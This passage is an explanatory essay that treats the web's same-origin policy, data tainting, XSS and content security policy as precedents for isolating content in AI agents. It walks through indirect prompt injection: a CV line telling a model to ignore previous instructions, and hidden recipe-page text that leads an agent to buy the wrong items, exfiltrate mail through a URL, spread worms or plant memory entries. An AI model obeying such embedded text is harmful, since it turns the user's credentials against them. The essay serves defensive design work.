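# The web's same-origin policy as a precedent for isolating content in AI agents

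## How web pages and agent contexts mix content from many parties

The same-origin policy is a browser security rule that stops a script on one website from reading another website's data unless the other site allows it. Netscape added the rule to its browser in 1995, shortly after making web pages programmable, and every modern browser has some form of it. Browsers need it because they handle material from many parties at once, some of them hostile, for a user who is logged in to several sites.

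Like web browsers, AI agents now take in content from many parties. An agent is a program in which a language model reads text and uses tools, such as a mailbox or a shop, to carry out a user's request. The text comes from the user, the companies that built the tools and whoever wrote the web pages the agent visits. It all arrives in one sequence, and by default no rule like the browser's same-origin policy applies to it. How far the web's experience can guide the design of agents depends first on how similarly browsers and agents handle the content they take in.

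### What a browser does with a page

A person who opens a recipe at https://recipes.example usually gets a page with content from several companies. The browser first receives a file of HTML, the markup language that gives a page its text and structure. The HTML contains the addresses of other files that the browser then fetches, such as photographs from an image host, a script from an analytics firm, and a frame from an advertising network. A script is a program that the browser runs inside the page, for example to double the quantities when the reader changes "serves 2" to "serves 4". A frame is a window within the page that shows another page, such as an advert from https://ads.example.

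Browsers tell sites apart by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. The soup and bread pages at https://recipes.example share an origin. The shop at https://shop.example has a different one, and so does http://recipes.example, because its scheme is http. The advert in the frame keeps its own origin, but the analytics script runs as part of the recipe page that includes it, with the same rights as the recipe site's own code. The recipe site gives the analytics firm this authority by including the script, without any attack taking place.

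Cookies add the user's identity to this mixture. *Cookies*, a draft internet standard (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026), defines a cookie as state that a server stores in the browser to maintain a session over a mostly stateless protocol. When a customer logs in, shop.example might store the value "session=81f3" in the browser. The browser sends that value back with later requests, and the shop treats it as proof that they come from the customer.

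Once a site had set a cookie, browsers traditionally attached it to every request to that site, even when another site's page had prompted the request. W3C, the web's standards body, calls this model "ambient authority". A hidden form on the recipe page could therefore submit an order to the shop with the customer's cookie attached. Browsers have since narrowed this behaviour, though it took them decades.

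### What an agent host does with a context

An agent host is the application that runs the model, assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. Claude Code and Codex, which write and run software for their users, are examples. The context is the sequence of text and images the model reads before it produces its next output. For a shopping request, it might contain the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, descriptions of a few dozen tools and the full text of a recipe page.

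In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined twelve widely used hosts and found that they also load configuration, memory files from earlier sessions, lists of the folders on the user's disk and recent commit messages. Someone who named one of those folders may therefore have written part of what the model reads.

A tool is an operation that the model can request by name, such as "get_weather" with a city as its argument. Many tools reach the host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agent hosts; a weather company might run one that offers "get_weather". *Tools* (2026), a page of the MCP specification, describes how the host asks the server for its list of tools and receives a name, a plain-language description and a schema of arguments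 for each. The model picks a tool, and the host sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The server's operator controls both the description and the result, and both enter the model's context.

Li and colleagues write this loop as two equations:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T}), \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E})$$

Here $C_i$ is the context in round $i$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of available tools, $M$ is the model, and $T_i$ is the tools the model selects. The host runs those tools against the environment $\mathcal{E}$, which consists of the files, websites and services they can reach. The second equation matters more for security because whatever a tool returns can join the context from which the model chooses its next call. A web page that the agent fetches in round 3 is therefore an input to its decision in round 4, alongside the user's request.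 Hosts label the parts of the context with roles such as "user" and "tool", and vendors train their models to rank these roles, but the model still reads all the parts together.

Agents are useful because of this mixing. In an example from the MCP specification, a shop's server offers a tool, "create_basket", which returns the text "Created basket bsk_a1b2c3". A second tool, "add_item", needs that identifier as an argument. The protocol keeps no session connecting the two calls, so the model has to copy the identifier from the first result into the second call. The model can copy any other string in its context into a call the same way, including a sentence from somebody's email.

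In the Model Context Protocol's architecture, the host opens a separate client for each server, and servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The host keeps the full history and "manages context aggregation across clients". A malicious recipe server therefore cannot query the mail server itself, but it can return text to a model that can. The architecture separates the server programs but leaves the host to enforce any further boundary.

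### Content that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

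The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and researchers at first assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants text where the model will retrieve it, without touching the victim's session. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing an untrusted page resembles executing untrusted code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, on code-completion engines and on their own GPT-4 applications. When a user had Bing Chat open beside a web page, text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer the model.

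Those systems are long obsolete, and the demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would work. The paper's list of threats is less dated. It includes an assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and emails the data out.

David C's post explains why prompt injection is hard to fix cleanly by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep data separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. From this he concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", though he doesn't prove it. Some techniques, such as marking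 external text as data, do make the attack harder. Still, the people who build these systems plan on the same assumption. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote on the project's blog in March that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure had a name in computer security before the web existed. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write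 to files in SYSX.

The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users may legitimately write there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission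 on its home directory, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program with authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it.

Tymshare's engineers first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. With capabilities, a user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to give.

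A browser with cookies fits the pattern closely. The cookies correspond to the compiler's permission, and the address in a hostile page's hidden form corresponds to the file name. The page's author supplies the address and the browser supplies the cookie, so the shop receives what looks like an order from its customer. Security engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery.

An agent with tools also fits the confused deputy pattern. The host holds the user's logins, a web page contributes text, and the model turns that text into a tool call that goes out with the user's credentials. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and a comparison with the Tymshare compiler supports him. The name of the compiler's statistics file was built into the program, while the name of the debugging file came from the user. A programmer could tell the two apart and, given the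 right mechanism, attach the right authority to each. In an agent's context, the model has to infer from the text whose wish a tool call serves, and the attacker wrote some of that text. If the model also had to pick the right authority for each call, the attacker could influence that choice.

A tool server can also be a confused deputy. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that this is the classic risk when a server uses its own credentials to act for many callers, and advises the operator to check on every call that the caller owns the shopping cart in question. The MCP specification has the same rule for servers with logins, treating a cart identifier as "a name, not a capability". This check keeps one customer's agent out of another customer's cart, but it doesn't stop a hostile web page from misdirecting an agent, because the call still comes from the right customer's agent with that customer's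 credentials.

### A recipe, a shop and a mailbox

For example, a user might ask an agent to read a recipe at recipes.example and put the ingredients in a basket at shop.example. The user is also logged in to email at mail.example, and the agent can use the mailbox because the user asked it to answer an invitation the day before. If nothing goes wrong, the agent fetches the page, picks out eight ingredients, creates a basket and adds them, without using the mailbox.

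Suppose the recipe's author, or a stranger in the comments, has added instructions for AI agents in white text on a white background. If the model follows them, the damage depends on which tools it can use.

- The agent buys the wrong things, say a particular brand of saffron in ten times the usual quantity. This is barely distinguishable from the task, since the user did ask for whatever the page lists.
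- The agent goes further than the user asked and places the order, or changes the delivery address.
- The agent searches the mailbox and sends away what it finds, which is exfiltration: sending a user's private data to a party not entitled to it. It doesn't even need to send an email. If it opens an address at recipes.example with the text of a message appended, the recipe site's server has the message.
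- The agent emails the hidden paragraph to the user's contacts, whose own agents then read it. Greshake and colleagues anticipated worms of this kind.
- The agent gives the user a link to a false login page for the shop, and the user trusts it more than the same link in a suspicious email.
- The agent saves the instruction in a memory file, which the host loads again in later sessions, long after the recipe page has left the context.

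The email theft requires three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The recipe task has all three, and no single tool is at fault. According to the maintainers of Model Context Protocol, a tool that searches emails is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, and the risk comes from combining it with other tools in a session. Their specification recommends that a person be able to see the inputs to any tool call before it runs and deny the call. That would stop the theft if the user looked closely at a long web address before approving it, but a user who just wants groceries ordered may not.

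If the recipe site, the shop and the mailbox were open in browser tabs, a script on the recipe page could not read the mailbox, because the two have different origins. Separating the sites as fully for an agent would break its task, since it has to carry the ingredients from the recipe site to the shop. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. Read strictly, this rule would stop an agent that had just read the recipe from adding anything to the basket, because the recipe's author has no rights at the shop. A workable boundary has to let through a list of ingredients but block an instruction to search the mailbox, even though both arrive as text on the same page.

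## The same-origin policy of 1995 and how browsers came to enforce it

Under the same-origin policy, browsers compare where a script and a document came from, regardless of what either contains, and do not try to distinguish data from instructions. Netscape's engineers developed the policy quickly, after patching security holes one at a time. In one version of the browser, they also offered a more ambitious scheme that let scripts read other sites' data but was meant to stop them from sending it elsewhere.

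### Scripts that could read other windows

Brendan Eich designed JavaScript at Netscape in May 1995. Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020) describe it in their history *JavaScript* as a simple language for snippets of code that the browser would run as it displayed a page. Navigator 2, the first browser to support it, also introduced frames, which let one window show documents from several servers. Cookies already existed, so some of those documents were pages only a logged-in user could see.

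Browsers let a script inspect another window as a set of objects, such as its address, its links and the contents of its forms. Without a limit on which windows it could inspect, a script on any page could make the browser load another page using the user's cookies and then read that page.

*Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, part of the Navigator 3-era handbook *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide*, describes how web pages could obtain users' private information. In Navigator 2.0, a script could open a window on "about:cache", where the browser listed the files it had stored. The script copied the links in that window into hidden fields of a form and submitted the form to its own server, which then had part of the user's browsing history. The window could be too small to notice. If the script opened "file:///" instead, it got a listing of the main directory of the user's disk and could work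 down from there through all the others. Another attack made the browser email an empty form as soon as someone opened the page, which revealed their email address.

Netscape responded to each discovery by removing an ability from JavaScript. For example, scripts could no longer read the list of pages the user had visited and could only move back and forward through it. The handbook calls these restrictions "hobbles" and says the method is weak because nobody can know when they have found the last hole. The then-current version of Navigator was four weeks old when bugs forced Netscape to prepare a replacement, according to a newspaper report that Ingram (1996), in *JavaScript bugs exposed*, forwarded to a security mailing list on 5 March.

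Version 2.0.1 closed many of the holes and let users switch JavaScript off, but people found new holes almost immediately. Netscape then released 2.0.2 with a much broader restriction. A script could not read the properties of any window or frame, or of anything inside it, if the contents had come from a different web server. This stopped both the "about:cache" and "file:///" attacks. It also prevented scripts from the internet from reading a company's internal pages, which the user's browser could reach from behind the firewall but the attacker could not.

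The general same-origin rule seems to have reached users only in 1996, although histories usually date the policy to 1995, when Netscape wrote JavaScript and released test versions of it. *JavaScript Security*, a chapter of a guide Netscape last updated in 1998, credits the restriction to "JavaScript 1.0 and later", which would include Navigator 2.0. However, the handbook, which dates from closer to the events, describes attacks on 2.0 and 2.0.1 that the rule would have stopped. In *The Same-Origin Saga*, Eich (2012) recalled creating the policy "under duress" for Netscape 2, 3 and 4, which fits a rule that grew over several releases. Other browsers didn't automatically have the rule. In Internet Explorer 3.0, a script could still load the folder behind the Windows Start menu into a hidden frame and list the user's programs.

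### What counts as the same origin

The check compares the scheme, host name and port of two addresses. For the page https://recipes.example/soup, it gives these results:

| Other address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| https://recipes.example/bread | Yes | Only the path differs |
| https://recipes.example:443/soup | Yes | 443 is the default port for https |
| https://recipes.example:8443/soup | No | Different port |
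| http://recipes.example/soup | No | Different scheme |
| https://www.recipes.example/soup | No | Different host name |
| https://shop.example/soup | No | Different host name |

The result in the second row would have been different under Netscape's guide. It defined the origin as part of the address's text, so http://company.com and http://company.com:80 failed the check even though both lead to the same server. Browsers now fill in the default port before comparing origins.

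*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) explains why each part of an origin matters. The scheme matters because an attacker who controls the network, such as a café's wireless connection, can alter a page sent over http but not one sent over https. If the two pages shared an origin, the altered page could read the protected one. The full host name matters because different people may run different hosts under one domain. At a university, students might publish pages at https://example.edu/~student/ while staff record marks at https://grades.example.edu/. If everything under example.edu shared an origin, a student's page could read the marks.

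The origin rule separates the students' pages from the marks, but it puts all those pages in one origin, where they can read each other. Browsers could in principle treat every address as its own protected area and require consent before any two interacted. Barth rejects this as too cumbersome for developers, because a web application usually consists of many files that work together.

### Reading, sending and embedding

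The policy's name suggests a wall around each site, but browsers treat reading, sending and embedding very differently.

The same-origin policy mostly forbids reading across origins. A script at recipes.example can't read the list of orders in a window showing shop.example, and if the script requests the list directly, the browser withholds the response. The shop can make an exception for named origins through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which was added much later.

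A browser generally lets a page send requests to other sites without their permission, for example by linking to them or submitting a form. It does limit the format of these requests, for instance by not letting the page add headers of its own choice. Barth explains that browsers don't go further because blocking requests to other origins would stop users from following links to them.

Embedding is mostly allowed too. A page can show another site's images, apply its style sheets, run its scripts and display its pages in a frame. What embedded content can do depends on its type. An image has no authority and can't read anything, whereas an embedded script, like the recipe page's analytics script, has the full authority of the page. Browsers therefore have to be careful about types. Some guess a file's type when the server appears to have labelled it wrongly, and a wrong guess can turn an "image"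 that a stranger uploaded into a page with the site's full authority.

The same-origin policy by itself stops neither cross-site scripting nor cross-site request forgery, though it is often described as the browser's protection against them. It is older than both terms, which date from 2000 and 2001. In cross-site scripting, the attacker's script is inside the trusted site's page, so it passes every origin check. In cross-site request forgery, the hostile page only needs to send a request, which the policy allows. Websites and browser makers later added other defenses against both attacks.

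The same gap matters for the agent with access to a mailbox. If it opened an address at recipes.example with a stolen message appended, the same-origin policy would allow the request. The policy stops a script from another origin from reading the mail, but the agent has already read both the mailbox and the recipe. Protecting the mail would require controlling what the agent sends.

### Data tainting in Navigator 3

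In 1996, Netscape tried to control what data scripts could send. Its engineers had noticed that the 2.0.2 rule also broke harmless scripts. Programmers could no longer put a debugging script on one website for other developers to use on their own pages, or write a script that followed links from site to site. *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, in JavaScript: The Definitive Guide, describes the alternative, which was to let scripts read private data but prevent them from exporting it.

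Navigator 3 did this by attaching a label, called a taint code, to each piece of data. Every server had its own code. Suppose a script on the recipe page read the delivery address from a form in the shop's window. With tainting switched on, the browser allowed this, and the address carried the code for shop.example. If the script joined the address to other text, extracted the postcode from it or passed it through a function, the result carried the same code. The script could use the data without restriction inside the browser.

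Copying was the easy case. A script could also reproduce a value without ever copying it:

```
if (hasOrdered) copy = true;
else copy = false;
```

The script never assigns the first variable to the second, yet the two end up equal. If the second variable, "copy", had no label, a script could remove the taint from any secret by testing it one bit at a time. Netscape therefore gave each window an accumulator, which collected the taint code of any value that a script tested in an "if", "for" or "while" statement. Once the recipe page's script had tested the shop's data, the script was itself tainted.

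Whenever a script was about to send something, the browser compared the taint in the window's accumulator, the taint on the data and the code of the destination server. Two codes were compatible if they were equal or if one of them was blank. If the codes were compatible, the request went ahead, so a shop's form could send a customer's address back to the shop. Otherwise, the browser showed a dialog box where the user chose whether to allow the request. The check covered every request for a web address as well as forms, because a script could otherwise leak the user's browsing history by inserting an image whose address contained it.

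A site could use a function called "untaint" to remove its own taint from data it was willing to share, but it couldn't remove another server's taint.

Tracking the labels took detailed work because scripts could turn text into code and run it later, or write new scripts into another window, and the labels had to be preserved in both cases. Navigator also let JavaScript exchange data with Java programs, whose data had no labels, so Netscape tainted everything that came back from Java.

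The scheme never became the default. To try it, users had to set the NS_ENABLE_TAINT environment variable before starting the browser. The handbook warned that they would see many more violations than they expected and spend a lot of time answering dialogs. It gave the unfinished user interface as one of the main reasons Netscape had left tainting off, and predicted that tainting would become the standard model in Navigator 4.0. Netscape removed it instead, and the *untaint* entry in the company's JavaScript reference lists the function as "removed in Navigator 4.0".

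Netscape's stated reason was that a replacement, signed scripts, provided greater security. A script digitally signed by its author could request extra privileges. One of these, "UniversalBrowserRead", let it pass the origin check for every document. The browser named the signer and asked the user whether to grant the privilege. Users could protect themselves from strangers' scripts by refusing, but once a user agreed, nothing tracked where the script sent the data. Netscape's guide gives no evidence that signed scripts were more secure, and the two schemes protected against slightly different things.

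Signed scripts also had a problem with mixed content, because scripts on one page could redefine each other's functions, and an unsigned script could therefore change what a signed one did. Netscape treated every script on a page as signed only by the parties who had signed all of them, so a single unsigned script removed the extra privileges from the rest. David C cites a similar rule for language models, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Netscape relaxed its rule by letting authors put the unsigned script in a separate layer of the page, where it could run without affecting the others.

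Fifteen years after Navigator 3, Barth wrote that taint tracking and similar models "proved difficult to implement at the time" and noted recent interest in reviving some of these ideas. None of these documents reports how many attacks tainting stopped or how often it interrupted people. The episode is good evidence that a browser maker in 1996 couldn't make label tracking pleasant enough to turn on for everybody, but it's weak evidence against labelling data in general. Researchers have since returned to the idea for agents.

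### Exceptions and leaks

After tainting was removed, the origin check remained, with a growing number of exceptions. Navigator 3 had introduced one for large websites that spread their pages over several servers. It let a script set the "document.domain" property to a shorter form of its own host name. In the example from Netscape's guide, a page at www.company.com sets the property to "company.com" and then passes the check with pages at company.com. Browsers later required both pages to set the property. Even so, a page that sets it is open to pages on every other host under the same domain that do the same, including a host that an attacker has taken over.

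Different browser features also applied different versions of the rule. According to Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, browsers ignore "document.domain" when a script uses XMLHttpRequest, a function that sends a request and reads the response. Two pages might therefore be able to read each other's windows but not fetch each other's data. Earlier, Netscape had checked access to a page's list of forms but forgotten to check access to a form by name. When it closed that gap in JavaScript 1.2, it had to warn developers that existing pages might stop working.

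Cookies follow a different boundary because they predate the modern idea of an origin. Two servers at recipes.example on different ports have different origins, but the browser sends both the same cookies. If the recipe site's owner lets someone else run a discussion board on port 8080 of the same host, that person can receive the cookies that identify the recipe site's users. Barth identifies such mismatches as a source of vulnerabilities.

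Some information also leaks without any script reading another site's page. A script can't read the pixels of an image from another origin, but it can read the image's height and width, because the page has to leave room for the image. If a site serves one size of image to logged-in users and another to everyone else, a script on a different site can use the size to detect whether the user is logged in.

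History sniffing exploited the different colours browsers give to visited and unvisited links. A page could include links to thousands of sites and use a script to check the colour of each one. The same-origin policy didn't prevent this, because the links belonged to the page itself. Andrew Clover described the attack on a security mailing list in 2002, but for some years people regarded it as mostly theoretical. In 2010 Dongseok Jang and colleagues found well-known websites using it. Epic Marketplace, an advertising company, used it to test for visits to more than 54,000 domains, until the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the company.

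David Baron of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed the defence that the major browsers adopted. The browsers limited how a page could style visited links and returned the same result to scripts whether or not a link had been visited. But people could still see the difference. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran an experiment with 307 participants in which they disguised links as puzzles, so that a person's answers could reveal which sites they had visited. Later researchers found timing differences that revealed the same information.

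The same-origin policy came under more pressure as sites included more material from elsewhere. *How the Web Tangled Itself* examined 659,710 archived documents from the most important websites of each year between 1997 and 2016 and reported a constant rise in applications that involve several origins.

### A standard written afterwards

Barth's *The Web Origin Concept* (RFC 6454) appeared in December 2011, about fifteen years after browsers began applying the policy. He writes that the model "evolved largely organically" and that the size of the unit it protects is partly "a historical artifact". He defined a common procedure for working out an origin and comparing two origins, but left many details of what an origin may do to the standards that define particular features, such as HTML.

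Some addresses have no server behind them, so the procedure handles them differently. A "data:" address contains the whole document, and the browser gives it a new, unique origin, so two copies of the same address have different origins. For files on the user's disk, Barth leaves the choice to browser makers, some of whom had given local files a great deal of access. He considers it safest to give every file its own origin.

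The document also repeats a warning from Collin Jackson and Adam Barth's *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins* (2008) against giving a privilege to only some pages in an origin, as designers of new browser features are often tempted to do. Browsers don't isolate pages within an origin, so a page without the privilege can usually get it from one that has it.

A server can limit a cookie to one student's part of a site, so that the browser attaches it to requests for https://example.edu/~alice/ but not for https://example.edu/~bob/. But a script on Bob's page can open Alice's page in a frame and, because the origins match, read that frame's cookies. The browser checks the path when it attaches cookies to requests, but not when it decides whether one page's script can access another page. Jackson and Barth advise granting or withholding privileges for whole origins.

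The warning applies fairly strongly to agents, because one model reads every part of a context, however the host labels the parts. An untrusted paragraph can therefore still influence how the model uses a privilege that the host meant for a trusted one.

### Spectre and Site Isolation

Until 2018, browsers relied mostly on their own code to enforce the origin check. When a script asked for an object in another window, the browser compared the two origins and refused if they differed. The object could be in the same process as the script, a process being a running program with its own area of memory. Chrome had divided its work among several processes since 2008, but it often put different sites in the same one, such as an advert in a frame and the page around it.

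Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, made this arrangement unsafe. To save time, modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the result. In outline, an attacking script looks up valid positions in a list many times, so that the processor comes to predict a valid position. The script then requests a position far outside the list. Before the processor finishes checking the request, it reads the byte of memory at that position and uses the byte's value to choose another piece of memory to fetch. The processor then discards the result, but the fetched piece remains in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The script works out the byte by timing its own reads to find which piece now loads quickly.

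A script could repeat this to read memory throughout its process, including pages from other origins. Even a bug-free browser check could not prevent this, because the script never requested the other page from the browser. Browser makers quickly made their clocks less precise to hinder the timing, but that only slowed the attack.

Charles Reis, Alexander Moshchuk and Nasko Oskov of Google described Chrome's longer-term answer in *Site Isolation* (2019). The project began before Spectre became public, to protect against attackers who exploit a bug to take over the process that displays a page. Chrome now restricts each of these processes to pages from a single site. The advert in the recipe page's frame gets its own process, which the operating system keeps out of the recipe page's memory. If the advert's process requests the recipe site's cookies, a more trusted part of the browser blocks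 the request.

Separate processes were not enough on their own, because pages can embed resources from any site. A hostile page could give the address of the shop's order data as the source of an image. The browser would fail to display the data as an image, but only after loading it into the hostile page's process, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore checks responses from other sites before delivering them to a page's process, and blocks certain types that don't belong in an image, such as web pages and structured data.

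The new boundary is coarser than an origin. Chrome defines a site as a scheme plus a registered domain, so https://recipes.example and https://www.recipes.example can share a process. The engineers chose this unit because two hosts under the same domain might use "document.domain" to start reading each other's windows at any moment, which requires them to be in the same process. A convenience feature from Navigator 3 thus helped determine how finely Chrome could divide its memory more than twenty years later. Barth had advised against isolating by registered domain, partly because browsers depend on lists to know where a registered domain begins, and those lists are hard to keep up to date.

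Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov found that the extra processes also increased Chrome's total memory use by 9 to 13 per cent, and Google accepted this increase for all of its desktop users.

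## Cross-site scripting and content security policy

Chrome's separate processes protect a page from scripts on other sites, but not from cross-site scripting (XSS), where the hostile script is inside the page. Attackers can often insert such a script because websites build many of their pages from text typed by users. Websites defend against XSS by escaping, which makes the browser display that text instead of running it as code, and by content security policy (CSP), a header that tells the browser which scripts a page may run. Escaping works wherever developers remember to do it properly, but most content security policies have given no protection against XSS.

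### How a stranger's script gets the site's authority

Suppose recipes.example lets readers comment on its soup recipe, and one of them posts this:

```
Lovely soup! <script>alert("More salt")</script>
```

The server stores the comment and copies it into the page it sends to the next visitor. When the visitor's browser reaches the "<script>" tag in the HTML, it treats what follows as a program. The browser gives that program the page's origin, https://recipes.example, as it does for the site's own code. The script then opens a small box containing the words "More salt".

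A malicious script in the same place could read anything on the page, including what the visitor typed into a form. It could also send requests to recipes.example with the visitor's cookie. The same-origin policy would allow this because the script and the data have the same origin. *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* (Stamm, Sterne and Markham, 2010) says XSS is possible because the browser can't tell the content a server meant to send from content an attacker injected.

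The soup comment is an example of stored XSS, which affects everyone who opens the page. In reflected XSS, the script is in a link instead. If someone searches the recipe site for "soup", the server might return a page that says "No recipes found for soup", copying the word from the address of the request. An attacker can send people a link with a script in place of the word:

```
https://recipes.example/search?q=<script>alert("More salt")</script>
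```

The server stores nothing, but it copies the script into the page it returns to anyone who follows the link.

On 2 February 2000, the CERT Coordination Center, which issued security warnings from Carnegie Mellon University, described both forms in a joint advisory with several US government bodies. Operators of discussion boards had long filtered messages, but operators of many other sites had overlooked reflected scripts because they saw no reason for users to send malicious code to themselves. Even a server's standard "404 Not Found" page could be vulnerable. Encryption didn't help, because the victim's connection to the trusted site was genuine. Users could turn off scripts or be careful about which links they followed, but CERT considered neither a complete solution and left the repair to web developers.

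CERT had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Shockro (2000) forwarded the advisory to the Bugtraq security mailing list as *Fwd: CERT Advisory CA-2000-02*, with a note suggesting that there was "nothing seriously harmful about this" and asking for corrections.

### The Samy worm

MySpace, a social network with 32 million members, let people decorate their profiles with a limited set of HTML tags. Just after midnight on 4 October 2005, a 19-year-old named Samy Kamkar put a script in his. According to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, when another member viewed the profile, the script added Samy to the viewer's list of friends, wrote a line at the bottom of the viewer's own profile declaring Samy their hero, and copied itself there. It then spread in the same way to anyone who viewed that profile.

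Thirteen hours after Kamkar released the worm, he had more than 2,500 new friends. It spread faster as each altered profile passed it on to more visitors, reaching over a million members within about 20 hours. *XSS Worms & Viruses* (2007), a paper from the security company WhiteHat, calls it the first major worm to spread through XSS. It altered roughly one in 32 MySpace profiles without stealing a password or crossing an origin boundary, because every request came from a MySpace page in a logged-in member's browser.

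In *Technical explanation of The MySpace Worm*, Kamkar wrote that MySpace tried to block scripts by removing script tags, links containing JavaScript and attributes that run code when someone clicks on something. However, Internet Explorer and some versions of Safari also ran JavaScript inside style rules, which MySpace allowed. To block every script, MySpace would have had to know every way that every browser could start one.

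### Escaping

Escaping avoids this problem because it doesn't try to recognise dangerous text. In HTML, a tag begins with the character "<". If an author wants the reader to see that character, HTML provides a separate code for it, "&lt;". The recipe site's server can therefore replace each "<" and ">" in a comment before adding it to the page:

```
Lovely soup! &lt;script&gt;alert("More salt")&lt;/script&gt;
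```

When a site replaces each "<" in a comment with "&lt;", the browser shows the comment exactly as its author typed it, including any tags, and runs none of it. The same replacement works for every comment, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, because a comment can't open a tag without a "<". HTML has a fixed grammar, and every browser displays "&lt;" as "<", but language models have no equivalent.

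CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a guide that accompanied the advisory, explained how to handle this mixture of text and markup. The advisory itself recommended allowing only characters known to be safe, rather than removing dangerous ones, and checking them while generating the page. It also recommended declaring each page's character set, because the browser might otherwise choose one in which other bytes could stand for "<".

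West (2011) points out in *Content Security Policy* that escaping every piece of data that enters a site would, in principle, eliminate XSS. But the correct way to escape data depends on where it goes. A quotation mark is harmless in a paragraph, but inside a tag it can end one attribute and let an attacker start another. A link address beginning with "javascript:" can run code without containing any suspicious characters. A large site inserts data in thousands of places, and an attacker needs only one that a developer has missed. A site like MySpace also cannot escape everything, because its members want their formatting to work.

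### Scripts that a site includes on purpose

Escaping also doesn't protect against scripts that the site's owner has chosen to include. The recipe page's analytics script runs with the page's full authority but is hosted on the analytics firm's server. The firm, or anyone who breaks into that server, can change the script at any time to read what visitors type, and the recipe site's owner might not notice.

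*You Are What You Include*, by Nikiforakis, Invernizzi and colleagues (2012), is a large study of the scripts that websites load from other hosts. *Sandboxing Javascript*, by Desmet and Nikiforakis, reports that 88.45 per cent of the 10,000 most visited websites included at least one JavaScript library from another host. All the scripts on a page share its data and function names, so a malicious provider can steal from the page and from its other scripts. Developers also mistype the addresses of scripts, and an attacker who registers a mistyped domain can run code on the site without breaking into anything. Nikiforakis's summary of the study, also titled *You are what you include*, calls this attack typosquatting cross-site scripting.

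Scripts can load further scripts, so a site's owner may not know whose code is running. Ikram (2019) found that around half of websites displayed content they had not loaded directly. These chains of loading had fewer than three levels on about 85 per cent of sites, but some had more than 30. VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses for malware, classified 1.2 per cent of the third parties as suspicious.

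Subresource integrity can protect a site against changes to a third-party file. The developer adds a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, to the script tag. If the file that arrives has a different hash, the browser refuses to run it. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, found at least one such hash on about a quarter of pages. The method suits a fixed version of a library, but it breaks scripts that their providers update regularly, as advertising and analytics firms tend to do.

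### The design of content security policy

By the late 2000s, several researchers had proposed that sites tell the browser in advance what belongs on a page. Stamm and colleagues at Mozilla reviewed these proposals before presenting their own.

In Browser-Enforced Embedded Policies (BEEP), the browser hashed each script and ran only those the site expected, but it didn't restrict images, style sheets or plug-ins. SOMA required the site and the provider of each resource to approve each other, but the browser had to contact every provider before it could finish loading the page, and injected scripts written directly into the page still ran. Noncespaces put a random label on a site's legitimate markup each time the server sent a page, so that injected markup would lack the label. Stamm and colleagues objected that if an attacker's text was already in the site's database, the server might label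 that text too.

By default, CSP makes the browser ignore inline scripts, which are written directly in the page, and block functions that turn text into code. Developers have to move their scripts into separate files, whose addresses the browser can check against a list. The ban on inline scripts would stop the soup comment's script even if the recipe site had forgotten to escape it.

A policy for the recipe site, in the syntax that browsers later adopted, might look like this:

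```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
  script-src 'self' https://stats.example;
  img-src 'self' https://photos.example;
  frame-src https://ads.example;
  connect-src 'self';
  object-src 'none';
  report-uri /csp-reports
```

The server sends it as a header, separately from the HTML, so text injected into the page can't loosen it. Each line has its own job:

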